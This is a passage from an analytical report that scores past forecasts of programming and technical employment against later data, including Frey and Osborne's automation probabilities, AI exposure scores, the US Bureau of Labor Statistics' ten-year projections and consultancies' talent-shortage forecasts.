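|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | 58% |
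| Medium | 18 | −6% | 61% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | 50% |

Low-risk occupations did best, as the probabilities implied, but high-risk occupations did slightly better than medium-risk ones. The averages give an occupation with a few thousand workers the same weight as one with millions, so one small occupation, fashion and other models, raised the high-risk average by growing 131 percent. Without it, that average would be about −6 percent, the same as the medium-risk average.

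The sample includes only occupations at the two extremes of a separate score of AI use, and it leaves out both computer programmers and software developers. Two of its technical occupations went against the predictions. Technical writers, with an automation probability of 89 percent, grew by 9 percent, and mathematicians, with a probability of 4.7 percent, shrank by 16 percent. The pandemic occurred midway through the period, so these figures don't isolate the effect of technology.

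The 47 percent figure is **not scorable** as published, because its "unspecified number of years" has no end date. If people took it to mean that about half of jobs would disappear within ten years, it **missed**. As a twenty-year prediction, it is **still open** until 2033, although employment had moved very little in that direction by 2023.

### Scores for language models

After ChatGPT's release, researchers began to rate tasks instead of whole occupations. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues used human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge 19,265 O*NET tasks. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, describe the test as whether a language model could do the task as well as an average worker in half the time. The main score adds the share of tasks that a model could do alone to half the share that it could do with extra software. For example,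 if a model could do four of a job's ten tasks alone and four more with extra software, the job would score 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

Frey and Osborne had placed software developers among the safer occupations because the work needs originality. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews later exposure scores and reports that Eloundou and colleagues found the reverse, with occupations built on programming and writing, including software developers, highly exposed. The change in rank is real, although the scales measure different things. Frey and Osborne estimated the chance that a machine could do a whole job, while Eloundou and colleagues estimated the share of tasks a machine could speed up.

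Later scores use records of what people ask AI systems to do. Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024 and scored each occupation by how much of its work Copilot helped with and how successfully. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) built a similar score from use of Anthropic's Claude. A task counts as zero if people rarely bring it to Claude or if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it unsuitable. Other tasks count for at least half, rising with how often Claude does them with little human help. The average occupation scored 0.08. Broady and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that nearly 75 percent of computer programming tasks are automatable.

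The scores differ on much more than programming. Steele and Cruz compared seven of them, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated how several relate to pay. Besides the two scores already described, the table includes a 2018 score by Brynjolfsson and other colleagues that rates how well work activities suit machine learning. Webb (2020) measured the overlap between job tasks and AI patents, and Felten and colleagues (2021) matched human abilities to uses of AI.

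| Score | Correlation with pay | Two most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) | −0.07 | Mechanical drafters, morticians |
| Webb | +0.27 | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians |
| Felten and colleagues | +0.54 | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners |
| Eloundou and colleagues | +0.42 | Telephone operators, telemarketers |

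Frey and Osborne expected machines to replace mainly low-paid workers, while most exposure scores since 2020 are higher for better-paid workers. The first three scores in the table barely correlate with one another or with later ones. Newer scores agree somewhat more, partly because they share inputs. For example, Steele and Cruz's score has a correlation of 0.89 with Massenkoff and McCrory's, and both use Claude records from 2025.

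Exposure scores based on records of use also depend heavily on judgement. Steele and Cruz found no use of Claude in their data for 85 percent of the tasks they examined, so they assumed that AI could do 5 percent of each. For the most requested tasks, they assumed 80 percent. Their scores for occupations ranged from 5 to 62 percent with Claude's data but only from 27 to 40 percent with ChatGPT's, which OpenAI had published in much broader categories.

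### How well the newer scores predicted employment

Broady and colleagues found that jobs in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores grew by about 4 percent from 2019 to 2024, while jobs in those with the lowest scores fell by about 1 percent. Most of that period came before anyone could use these tools at work, so this is weak evidence against displacement. From May 2022 to May 2024, jobs grew by roughly 2 percent in the high-scoring group and 5.7 percent in the low-scoring one. That is also only weak evidence for displacement, because the low-scoring group was still recovering from the pandemic.

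Gan's tests of exposure scores from early 2023 had a similar problem, because the more exposed occupations were already growing more slowly before the pandemic.

The clearest falls are in narrower markets. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Demirci and colleagues (2025) that found freelance advertisements for writing and programming fell by about 21 percent. Clients can easily stop buying freelance work, so it should react before regular employment does. In Denmark, by contrast, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects on workers of less than 1 percent.

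The newer scores rate both programming and software development as highly exposed, yet programmer jobs have kept falling while developer jobs have kept growing. Frey and Osborne's much cruder method did distinguish between the two occupations.

### Was exposure ever a forecast?

Frey and Osborne said from the start that they were estimating what machines could do, not what employers would choose to do, which is their answer to the objection that the jobs still exist. They kept this position in the journal version, *The future of employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2017). They also argued that official projections lag behind technology because the projections rely on past staffing patterns, which can't reflect inventions that are only starting to spread. That is a fair description of the projections, but Handel's data to 2023 came out much closer to them than to mass job loss.

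The distinction between exposure and job loss is sound economics. Steele and Cruz illustrate it with a formula for a job that produces reports:

Y = [0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5 × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the number of reports, *A* is the input from software, *H* is the input of human work, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Ten units of each input produce 10 reports. If AI then makes the software twice as effective, output rises to 13.3 reports when people and software mostly need each other (ρ = −1), and to 14.8 when software can easily replace people (ρ = 0.8).

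Now suppose customers still want only 10 reports. With the same improvement in software, the firm needs 6.7 units of human work in the first case, a cut of a third, and 1.8 in the second, a cut of more than four fifths. Exposure scores leave out both ρ and customers' demand, so none can predict how many jobs there will be.

That defends Frey and Osborne against the criticism that 47 percent of jobs did not disappear, but not against Coelli and Borland, who tested only whether the probabilities helped to explain which occupations grew faster. If technology affects jobs and the probabilities measure its reach, they should have helped at least a little more than the older routine-work categories did.

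Even with this defence, their claims about technology can still be checked. They thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades, because nobody could state creative values clearly enough to program them. Generative AI learned from examples instead. Broady and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as human ones, and language models scored 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56 percent for people. Software developers' jobs have so far held up, as Frey and Osborne's ranking implied, but the reason they gave for expecting this has not held up.

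Eloundou's scores and those that followed measure capability more consistently than Frey and Osborne's probabilities do, and the people who produced them can more credibly say they never made a forecast. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on what a high score means for a worker, who might lose the job, need retraining or simply get more done. The scores also describe today's tasks, and firms may reorganise work so that some of those tasks no longer exist. As employment forecasts the scores are **not scorable**, and a student who uses one to choose a career is adding their own forecast.

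## The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections

Handel found that employment up to 2023 had followed the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections much more closely than the predictions of mass job loss. The Bureau publishes its projections every year for about 800 occupations, giving the number of jobs in a base year, the number projected ten years later and the percentage change. Anyone can score a round of projections once its ten years are up, and the Bureau has scored several itself.

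### From the labour force to a single occupation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first projects the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one. It extends past trends in the share of each demographic group that is in the labour force, then applies the projected shares to the Census Bureau's population projections.

The Bureau then enters its labour force projection into a model of the whole economy. Because it assumes full employment in the target year, total employment is roughly the labour force minus people between jobs. The Bureau also models about 300 industries individually and, according to its *Industry Projections Evaluation*, makes their job totals add up to the total for the economy.

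Finally, analysts divide each industry's jobs among occupations. They start with the industry's current staffing pattern, the share of its jobs that each occupation holds, and decide whether each share will rise or fall. Suppose an industry has 100,000 workers, 2,000 of them programmers, and the Bureau projects that it will grow to 110,000. If programmers keep their 2 percent share, there will be 2,200 of them, a rise of 10 percent. If analysts expect automation to cut the share to 1.5 percent, there will be 1,650, a fall of 17.5 percent. The Bureau uses these adjustments to account for most of the effects it expects a technology to have on particular occupations.

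In its 2024–34 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered programmers' share of employment across all industries, citing automation that makes them more efficient. It also projected a falling share in computer systems design because other computer workers there increasingly do the programming. It raised developers' share because more devices contain software, and it said research on AI, robotics and autonomous vehicles would add to demand.

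The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that if faster AI progress made every industry more productive at the same rate, its method would show higher output and the same number of jobs. Uneven gains would change the results, but the Bureau has no data on which industries would gain most, so it assumes that technology advances at its past pace. In August 2026 it projected 3.5 percent more jobs in 2035 than in 2025, whereas the median forecast on Metaculus is for a 4 percent fall in overall employment by 2035. The Bureau's figure is poor evidence against the forecasters, because its method rules out in advance the kind of outcome they are trying to estimate.

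### The three latest rounds

| Projected change in jobs | 2023–33 | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −9.6% | −6% | −7.3% |
| Software developers | +17.9% | +15.8% | +10% |
| All computer occupations | +11.7% | +9% | +6% |
| All occupations | +4.0% | +3% | +3.5% |

The latest programmer figure comes from Wagedex, a website that republishes the Bureau's data. The others come from the Bureau's own tables.

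The Bureau nearly halved its projected growth rate for developers in two years, while its projection for the whole economy barely changed. BLS (2025) gives the earlier projection as a rise from 1,692,100 developers in 2023 to 1,995,700 in 2033. BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives the newer one as a rise from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035. The Bureau now expects 103,100 fewer developers in 2035 than it had expected for 2033.

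The Bureau also lowered its projections for most other computer occupations. Between the 2023–33 and 2025–35 rounds, projected growth fell from 11.8 to 5.7 percent for software testers, from 9.0 to 3.8 percent for web developers, and from 8.2 to −0.1 percent for database administrators. Projected growth for data scientists rose slightly, from 33.5 percent in the 2024–34 round to 34.6 percent in the latest.

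The Bureau doesn't explain the lower rate on its page for developers, which lists only reasons for growth, such as AI, connected devices and computer security. Some of the cut may reflect recent data. By the Bureau's count, which includes the self-employed, the number of developers rose by only 25,700 between 2023 and 2025, and a method that extends past trends will tend to project less growth after two weak years. The lower rate is therefore not clear evidence that the Bureau has become more worried about AI.

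### Scoring programmers and developers

The bureau's 2012–22 projections reportedly showed programmer jobs growing by about 8 percent. Those jobs instead fell by 37 percent between May 2012 and May 2019 and kept falling after that, so the projection **missed**, and even its direction was wrong. The bureau's method makes this mistake easy. When the industries that employ programmers are growing, it projects more programmer jobs unless analysts cut programmers' share of those industries' jobs by more than enough to offset the growth.

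The later projections have the right direction, but programmer jobs have already fallen further than the Bureau expected. It projected a 9.6 percent fall over 2023–33, and jobs fell by 16 percent between May 2024 and May 2025 alone. For 2024–34, BLS's *Computer Programmers* gives a fall from 121,200 to 113,900, or 6 percent. The employer survey would show a fall of that size by 2034 only if programmer jobs grew by about 12 percent from their May 2025 level, reversing a decline that has run since at least 2012. Both projections are **still open**, but they will probably miss.

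Simple extrapolation would have pointed to a much steeper decline than the Bureau projected. Programmer jobs fell by 11.2 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, and ten more years at that rate would cut them by about 70 percent. The actual fall may be much smaller, because shrinking occupations often level off and some of the lost jobs were probably retitled. But the Bureau needs a strong reason to expect the decline to slow to less than 1 percent a year, and the reasons it gives, automation and the shift of programming to other workers, both suggest further decline.

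The 2023–33 projection for developers is also **still open**. Steady growth toward the projected 303,700 extra jobs would have added about 60,700 in the first two years, but the actual increase was less than half that. Growth could still pick up, since the Bureau doesn't try to predict business cycles.

### The Bureau's own evaluations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics evaluated its 2012–22 projections in January 2024 and its 2014–24 projections in April 2026. Both evaluations compare the projections with a naive method that assumes each occupation keeps its share of all jobs.

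| | 2012–22 | 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational groups with the right direction | 77% | 86% |
| Projected growth | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Actual growth | 13.2% | 12.9% |
| Error for the 22 major groups (benchmark) | 8.7 (10.1) | 9.6 (11.5) |
| Error for detailed occupations (benchmark) | 17.1 (17.8) | 19.6 (21.1) |
| Detailed occupations where the Bureau was closer | 432 of 748 | 475 of 820 |
| Error for computer and mathematical jobs (benchmark) | 0.28 (0.45) | 0.45 (0.62) |

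The Bureau measures error by adding up the gaps, in percentage points, between each occupation's projected and actual share of all jobs. Half of the total is the share of jobs that the projection put in the wrong occupation. For detailed occupations in 2014–24, that was 9.8 percent, compared with roughly 10.5 percent for the benchmark, which assumes no change in the mix of occupations. The analysts' work on industries and staffing patterns therefore improved on the benchmark by less than one percentage point.

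The two columns aren't strictly comparable because the 2014–24 evaluation mapped old occupation codes to new ones, so it included the kinds of occupations that the earlier evaluation left out.

The Bureau did better on computer jobs, but its projections were cautious. In 2014–24 the share of computer and mathematical jobs rose by 0.62 points, which is also the benchmark's error because the benchmark holds shares constant. The Bureau's error was 0.45 points, so it projected only about 0.17 points of the rise, a little more than a quarter. In 2012–22 it projected a little more than a third. Both rounds are therefore **partly met** for this group, because the Bureau got the direction right and beat the benchmark but projected much less growth than occurred.

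The Bureau also underestimated total growth in both rounds. It attributes the 2014–24 gap to the recovery from the 2008 recession and the expansion after the pandemic, and the 2012–22 gap to lower unemployment and a labour force that grew faster than projected. According to its *Projections Evaluations Homepage*, the Bureau did not evaluate its labour force or macroeconomic projections for 2014–24, so there is no official check for that round on the inputs it blamed for the 2012–22 gap.

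In the industry evaluation, the Bureau's projections for 2014–24 were much more accurate than the naive method's, but this is weak evidence of skill. The Bureau projected 149.1 million wage and salary jobs outside farming in 2024, and there were 158.6 million, an error of 6 percent. The naive method's error was 13 percent. That method extends a straight line through the ten years before the base year, which in this case included the recession. It projected 3.5 million construction jobs for 2024, when there were 8.2 million. The Bureau also expected the information sector, which includes software publishers, to shrink, but it grew.

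Older evaluations measured how often the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) correctly projected which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole. BLS was right 52 percent of the time for 2008–18 and reported 57 percent in another evaluation. Both rates are only slightly better than a coin toss.

### What other evaluations found

The Bureau has long been too cautious in projecting changes in the job mix. Veneri (1997) evaluated the projections for 1984–95 and found that they had the direction of change right for all nine major occupational groups, but that some of the worst errors for individual occupations came from growth rates that were too conservative. The largest source of error was the projected change in how industries use each occupation, which is where analysts account for new technology.

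Maxim Massenkoff, the economist who co-wrote Anthropic's exposure score, tested a much longer record. The Bureau has published its *Occupational Outlook* guides for about 80 years, but the older ones mostly describe prospects in words, so Massenkoff used a language model to turn the descriptions into numbers and compared them with later employment. According to Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025), a blog post on the paper, occupations with strong forecasts grew significantly more than those with weak ones, but extending each occupation's growth over the previous ten years would have worked nearly as well. Stekler and Thomas had found much the same for the 1989 projections.

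The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), a podcast episode featuring Massenkoff, reports that the third of occupations with the best outlook grew by 57 percent over two decades (about 2.3 percent a year), while the bottom third grew by 12 percent (about 0.6 percent a year). The forecasts are a useful guide for someone choosing a career, although past growth alone would have given them most of the same information. Hindsight may have biased the method, because a language model whose training data covers what later happened to an occupation may interpret an old description too generously. This would make the forecasts look better than they were.

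The old guides also show that a plausible story about technology can lead to a poor forecast. In 1963 the Bureau expected airline employment to grow more slowly because supersonic airliners would carry more traffic without a matching increase in planes and crews, but supersonic travel never became common.

Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, concluded that the Bureau often gets the direction right but has underestimated the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. Computer jobs as a group fit this pattern. Their share of jobs rose 2.6 times as much as projected in 2012–22 and 3.6 times as much in 2014–24.

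Heppner's most striking case is data scientists, whose jobs grew by 553 percent against a projection of 23 percent. The projection was right about the direction but is still a **miss**, because actual growth was 24 times the projected rate. Some of that growth may be relabelling. The official classification had no separate code for data scientists before its 2018 revision, so any comparison with an older projection depends on which old codes they are matched to. Heppner also found projections that were too high, such as the Bureau's expectation that the long decline in secretarial jobs would level off.

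The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland (2026) found that state versions of the projections perform about as well as the national ones. It decided to keep using the national figures because they cover more occupations.

### How AI entered the projections

The Bureau handles AI as it does any other technology. Bureau economists Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) write in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* that analysts generally adjust the model for a new technology only when research gives a clear expectation of how it will affect employment.

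There are two precedents for how the Bureau projects a new technology's effect on jobs. In the early 2000s, digital cameras were replacing film. Before the job data showed any decline, the Bureau projected that employment of photographic process workers would fall 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014. In the 2010s, many people expected self-driving trucks to replace drivers, but the Bureau judged that regulation and safety concerns would delay the trucks and did not adjust its model. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

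Both decisions got the direction right, but the number of photographic process workers fell by 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800, which was nearly three times the projected fall. The Bureau presents this case as a success, but its adjustment was much too small, even though the technology was already on sale and its effect was obvious.

For the 2023–33 projections, which the Bureau was finalising in June 2024, Machovec and colleagues considered how generative AI might affect developers' employment. It is well suited to writing, testing and documenting code, which could reduce the number of developers a project needs. But it could also increase demand for software by making it cheaper, and companies would need developers to build AI systems. They saw no clear evidence that the reduction would outweigh the added demand, and the Bureau projected that developers' employment would grow 17.9 percent.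 They also expected software to estimate car damage from photographs, and the Bureau projected that employment of insurance appraisers who assess damaged cars would fall 9.2 percent.

*Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a BLS staff poster on the 2024–34 projections, describes how analysts used exposure scores, first those of Felten and colleagues and then those of Eloundou and colleagues, to find the occupations most likely to change. The analysts then studied those occupations, considered productivity and possible new demand, and adjusted the staffing patterns conservatively.

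The poster also predicted that computing jobs centred on design would grow faster than those centred on production, and that other workers would use AI to do some programming themselves. It said AI-written code might be less secure, which would create work for testers and security analysts. Developer jobs have recently risen while programmer jobs have fallen, which fits the prediction about design and production. The prediction about testers looks weaker, since employers had 6.5 percent fewer of them in May 2025 than a year earlier and the Bureau has since cut its projection for them.

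In the 2025–35 round, the Bureau expects AI to create jobs as well as remove them. It projects growth of 25.1 percent in data centres and related services and attributes much of the expected growth in electricity generation to AI. It also expects automation, including AI, to contribute to the loss of 752,100 office and administrative jobs. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* reports that analysts looked at AI agents and image generators as well as language models. Most of their changes were in computer, arts, business administration and legal work.

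### The 2026 exposure ranking

Alongside that round, the Bureau published its first ranking of occupations by exposure to AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes how the Bureau combined five existing scores. Three, from Felten and colleagues, Eloundou and colleagues, and Eisfeldt and colleagues, estimate what AI could do in each job. The other two draw on use of Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

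The Bureau first replaced each score with a percentile rank, the percentage of occupations that scored lower. It then took the median rank across the three theoretical scores and the median across the two usage scores. For example, an occupation that ranks at 90, 80 and 60 on the theoretical scores and at 70 and 50 on the usage scores has medians of 80 and 60. A clustering program then grouped all 831 occupations by the similarity of their two medians into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. TechInformed reports that 206 of them, including web developers and customer service representatives, are in the very high category.

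Ranks can combine scores that measure different things, but they discard the amount of exposure. If AI became able to do twice as much of every job, no occupation would change category. The theoretical scores also assume that AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023, three years before the ranking came out. The Bureau lists this assumption as a limitation and says that a category is not a forecast of growth or decline. The ranking is **not scorable** as an employment forecast.

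According to CBS News, Anthropic found in March 2026 that the Bureau projects slower growth to 2034 for occupations more exposed to AI. However, the projections and Anthropic's exposure score share some of their evidence. The Bureau had used exposure scores to decide which occupations to study for that round, and Anthropic's score relies partly on the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The projections and the score would therefore probably agree to some extent even if the ratings were wrong.

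### Whether the caution is justified

The best argument for the Bureau's approach is that predictions of rapid displacement have usually been premature. Machovec and colleagues say that displacement tends to take longer than technologists expect because employers need time to work out how to use a new tool. Their truck driver example supports this, as does Handel's comparison for 2010 to 2023. For developers, economic theory doesn't settle whether AI will raise or lower employment, and Crane and Soto found that coder employment kept growing after ChatGPT's release, though much more slowly. Including a large AI effect in the 2023–33 projections would have required guessing both its size and its direction.

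The main argument for larger adjustments is that the Bureau tends to project too little change, as Veneri and Heppner found and its own figures for computer jobs show. If a forecaster's adjustments are usually too small, the evidence justifies making them larger, whatever one's view of AI. Larger adjustments wouldn't always lower the projections, since the Bureau underestimated the growth of computer jobs as well as the decline of programmers.

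Heppner proposes that the Bureau should justify any departure from an established trend and publish uncertainty ranges. A range would especially help readers of the developer projection, because the single figure of 17.9 percent doesn't show how closely balanced the Bureau thought the effects were. In its August 2026 release, the Bureau does advise readers to focus on the direction and relative size of changes rather than on precise values. The recent projections look better on that basis, since the Bureau expected employment to grow faster for developers than in the average occupation and to shrink for programmers, and both happened in the year to May 2025.

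The Bureau's caution would hurt its projections most if AI changed technical work quickly. The employer survey behind its staffing patterns is slow to show such changes, and the Bureau waits for convincing evidence before it adjusts a pattern, so the projections would lag even further behind.

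## Consultancies' forecasts of shortages and of developers' work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains its methods and evaluates its old projections. Consultancies and market research firms often publish their forecasts about technical jobs in press releases for longer reports that they sell to clients, so the public sees the forecasts without most of the methods. Some of their best-known forecasts estimated how many workers employers would be short. Others concerned the jobs that AI would create or remove, or the share of developers who would use AI tools. The forecasts about tools have been the most accurate, and their main error was being too low.

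### How a shortage figure is built

A forecaster predicts a shortage by estimating how many workers employers will want in some future year and subtracting an estimate of how many will be available. Both estimates usually assume that pay stays the same. Suppose 100,000 data analysts now earn $100,000 a year each. The forecaster expects employers to want 150,000 of them in five years, and expects universities and training courses, at their present rate, to raise the number available to 120,000. The forecast is a shortage of 30,000.

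In practice, employers who can't fill their posts tend to offer more money. Higher pay draws people in from other jobs and also persuades some employers to do without another analyst. Let *w* be pay as a multiple of today's pay. Suppose the elasticity of labour demand is −0.5, so that employers want about 0.5 percent fewer analysts for each 1 percent rise in pay, and that the number available rises by about 0.5 percent. Then:

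Analysts wanted = 150,000 × w^(−0.5)

Analysts available = 120,000 × w^(0.5)

Supply and demand are equal when *w* = 150,000 / 120,000 = 1.25, so a 25 percent pay rise closes the gap, at about 134,000 analysts. About 14,000 more people enter the occupation, and employers drop about 16,000 of the posts they wanted to fill at the old pay. If more people can retrain, so that the number available rises by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in pay, a much smaller pay rise is enough.

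| | Change in pay | Wanted | Available | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay held fixed | 0% | 150,000 | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| Pay adjusts, few people retrain | +25% | 134,000 | 134,000 | 0 |
| Pay adjusts, many people retrain | +9% | 143,000 | 143,000 | 0 |

Shortages can still occur and last for years, because earning a degree takes time and employers are often slow to raise pay for everyone. But a forecast built this way is a better guide to the coming pressure on pay and training than to the number of jobs that will go unfilled.

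Because a shortage is demand minus supply, a small percentage error in either forecast can also cause a much larger one in the shortage. If employers want 10 percent fewer analysts than forecast, the shortage of 30,000 falls by half. If supply is also 12.5 percent higher than forecast, there is no shortage, even if pay stays the same.

### McKinsey and the data scientists

The McKinsey Global Institute forecast in 2011 that by 2018 the United States would be short of 140,000 to 190,000 people with deep analytical skills. It compared expected demand with the supply that existing trends would produce, so it did not account for how students or employers might respond to the shortage.

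Five years later the gap was still substantial and possibly growing, according to BigDATAwire's *Tracking the Data Science Talent Gap* (2016). The article also cites a 2012 forecast by the research firm Gartner that the country would be short 100,000 data scientists by 2020. McKinsey's figure is larger partly because it also covered other people with analytical skills.

There is good evidence that data science skills were scarce around McKinsey's target date. The World Economic Forum's *Data Science In the New Economy* (2019) describes a shortfall in these skills, intense competition for people who had them, and a high pay premium. We would expect this from the worked example while supply is still catching up.

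Supply then began to catch up quickly. In *Solving the New Equation for Advanced Analytics Talent*, Brahm, Sheth and colleagues (2019) estimated the number of data scientists, data engineers, data architects and machine learning engineers for the consultancy Bain & Company, using job boards, professional listings, education statistics and interviews. They expected the number worldwide to double from half a million in 2018 to a million in 2020, as universities opened new courses and companies retrained their staff. For the United States they expected a rise from about 180,000 to 310,000, an increase nearly as large as the low end of the shortage McKinsey forecast.

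A year after McKinsey's target date, Brahm and colleagues at a rival consultancy also warned of a possible oversupply of data scientists in the United States, the job that had come to represent the shortage. They still expected too few data engineers, data architects and experienced managers. Their 2020 figures were forecasts too, so they can't prove that the shortage had ended.

McKinsey's forecast is **partly met**. Employers did struggle to find people with deep analytical skills in 2018, but no statistic counts the jobs that stayed empty for lack of them, so nobody can check the size of the predicted shortage. McKinsey was right that demand would boom. The number of data scientists grew far faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected, which also shows that employers managed to fill many of these jobs.

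### IDC's four million missing developers

In 2021 the market research firm IDC forecast that the worldwide shortage of full-time software developers would grow from 1.4 million that year to 4.0 million in 2025. IDC sold the report to clients, and other companies spread the forecast more widely. BairesDev, which supplies developers to other businesses, repeats it on its website in *Inside Today’s Software Developer Shortage*. Zoho, which sells low-code tools for building software with little programming, repeats it in an e-book, *The contribution of low-code platforms to contemporary digitization initiatives*. Mattiazzi cites the four million figure in an article for the business magazine Entrepreneur, *The Developer Shortage Crisis Could Devastate The Tech Workforce*.

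Zoho's e-book adds an intermediate figure of 1.8 million for 2022. All three numbers fit a shortage growing 30 percent a year, since 1.4 million × 1.3 is 1.8 million and 1.4 million × 1.3⁴ is 4.0 million. A detailed model could produce this smooth path, but so could an analyst who picked a growth rate and extended it.

IDC still expected a shortage after the technology industry began to cut hiring. In January 2023, IDC (2023) said that the lack of full-time developers would continue "throughout this decade" and was driving the market for low-code tools. That September, *Navigating the IT Talent Shortage* (Smith, 2023), an IDC white paper sponsored by Microsoft, forecast that more than 90 percent of the world's organisations would feel the pain of a shortage of IT skills by 2025. "Feel the pain" has no agreed measure, so this forecast is **not scorable**.

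JetBrains, which makes programming tools, estimates in its *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground* that the number of professional developers worldwide rose 28 percent, from 16.2 million in 2021 to 20.8 million in 2025. If IDC was right about the shortages, employers wanted 17.6 million developers in 2021 and 24.8 million in 2025, so demand would have grown 41 percent, or about 9 percent a year. The comparison is rough because the two firms may define a developer differently.

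In the United States the number of developers and testers has grown much more slowly than that since 2022, and employment of the youngest developers has fallen. If employers had been desperate for developers, they would have hired beginners and trained them.

Some evidence supports IDC. The trade publication CIO Dive put unemployment among American technologists below 3 percent and reported that IDC still saw the IT skills shortage worsening, although the firm expected AI coding tools to relieve some of it. Such low unemployment makes a glut of experienced staff unlikely. But the rate leaves out graduates who gave up on programming and took other work, and IT skills also include work other than programming, such as network administration. Experienced people may well have stayed scarce while beginners struggled, as Brahm and colleagues had already found in analytics.

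The figure of four million is **not scorable** because nobody counts the world's unfilled developer jobs. The forecast that the shortage would keep widening can be tested in the United States, where it **missed**. It missed largely because of its timing, since a forecaster who took the hiring boom of 2021 as normal would have projected far too much demand.

### Bain's AI talent gap for 2027

Bain & Company's *Widening talent gap threatens executives’ AI ambitions* (2025) contains the same kind of forecast for AI workers. The percentages below are the gap divided by the number of jobs.

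| Country | AI jobs in 2027 | AI workers in 2027 | Share unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | up to 1.3 million or more | under 645,000 | about 50% |
| India | over 2.3 million | about 1.2 million | about 48% |
| United Kingdom | up to 255,000 | 105,000 | up to 59% |
| Germany | 190,000–219,000 | 62,000 | 67–72% |
| Australia | up to 146,000 | 84,000 | up to 42% |

This forecast is **still open**, and it will be hard to score in 2027. The announcement doesn't define an AI job, which could mean anything from a researcher training models to an office worker managing a chatbot. Bain also calls its jobs figures "demand" for one country and "job openings" for another. Openings accumulate over a year as people change employers, while a talent pool is the number of people at one moment, so subtracting one from the other may not give the number of vacant posts.

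Bain's own data show that the labor market was adjusting. Job advertisements for AI skills had grown by 21 percent a year since 2019, and pay for those skills by 11 percent a year. At that rate pay rises by about two thirds in five years, which should attract many workers whom a projection of present trends would not count.

Bain can fairly answer that it published the figures to prompt retraining. It describes the American gap as a need to retrain up to 700,000 people, so if companies retrained them and the gap never appeared, the advice would have worked. That is a reasonable use for a shortage figure, but it means that Bain could not be shown wrong whether the jobs were filled or not.

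### Gartner's reversal on jobs

In December 2017, Gartner (2017) forecast that AI would create 2.3 million jobs in 2020 and eliminate 1.8 million, and that the net gain would reach two million jobs in 2025. Its analyst Svetlana Sicular argued that major innovations have historically brought temporary job losses, followed by a recovery. Gartner did not explain in the announcement how it arrived at these numbers.

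The forecast has a quantity and a date, but it is **not scorable**. No statistical agency records whether AI created a job. The two figures also differ by only 500,000 jobs, less than one for every 6,000 workers worldwide, in a year when the pandemic closed whole industries.

The nearest data come from Gartner (2020), which counted advertisements for AI jobs in the 12 largest economies between July 2015 and March 2019. IT departments' need for AI staff tripled over that time, and other departments posted more than twice as many AI jobs as IT departments did. The count covers only jobs for people with AI skills, so it leaves out, for example, a salesperson whom a company hired because AI had made its product cheaper. It also doesn't measure how many jobs AI removed.

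The forecast also contradicted Gartner's earlier predictions. *Gartner fails spectacularly with its 180 degree flip*, a post on Horses for Sources, the blog of the rival analyst firm HFS Research, reports that Gartner's head of research, Peter Sondergaard, had predicted that software, robots and smart machines would take over one in three jobs by 2025. Another Gartner analyst had predicted that "robo-bosses" would supervise more than three million workers by 2018.

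Sondergaard's forecast **missed**, because employment in the United States was higher in 2024 than a decade earlier. The robo-boss forecast is **not scorable**, because the result depends on whether an app that assigns trips to drivers counts as a boss.

Forecasters should change position on new evidence, so the reversal alone is a weak criticism of Gartner. HFS's stronger criticism is that Gartner offered no evidence for its new position. Gartner's announcement describes retailers that need fewer people at the checkout and reinvest some of the savings in training the staff who remain. As HFS points out, that means fewer jobs in the shop, and the example doesn't show where the new ones would come from.

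Gartner argued in its defence that most warnings of job losses "confuse AI with automation", when the main benefit of AI is to help people do their work. The two forecasts could both be right if automation destroyed jobs while AI created them. However, HFS noted that Gartner had called its own data "The Impact of AI Automation on Jobs", so Gartner had not separated the two either. HFS competes with Gartner for clients and gave no better estimate in its post. Its own evidence was a poll of 120 corporate buyers, of whom 40 percent didn't know what they would do with staff affected by automation.

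### Gartner on the use of coding assistants

Gartner's forecasts about developers' tools are much easier to check. The firm has published at least three versions (Gartner, 2023, 2024, 2025) and raised the number each time.

| Published | Share of enterprise software engineers using AI coding tools | Target year | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 50% | 2027 | |
| April 2024 | 75% | 2028 | under 10% in early 2023 |
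| July 2025 | 90% | 2028 | under 14% in early 2024 |

These forecasts specify a population, a share and a year, but not which survey would be used to check them. Gartner published the April 2024 version alongside a survey of 598 people from the third quarter of 2023, which found that 63 percent of organisations were testing, rolling out or already using AI code assistants. Organisations were therefore far ahead of their engineers in taking up the tools, and Gartner expected the engineers to follow.

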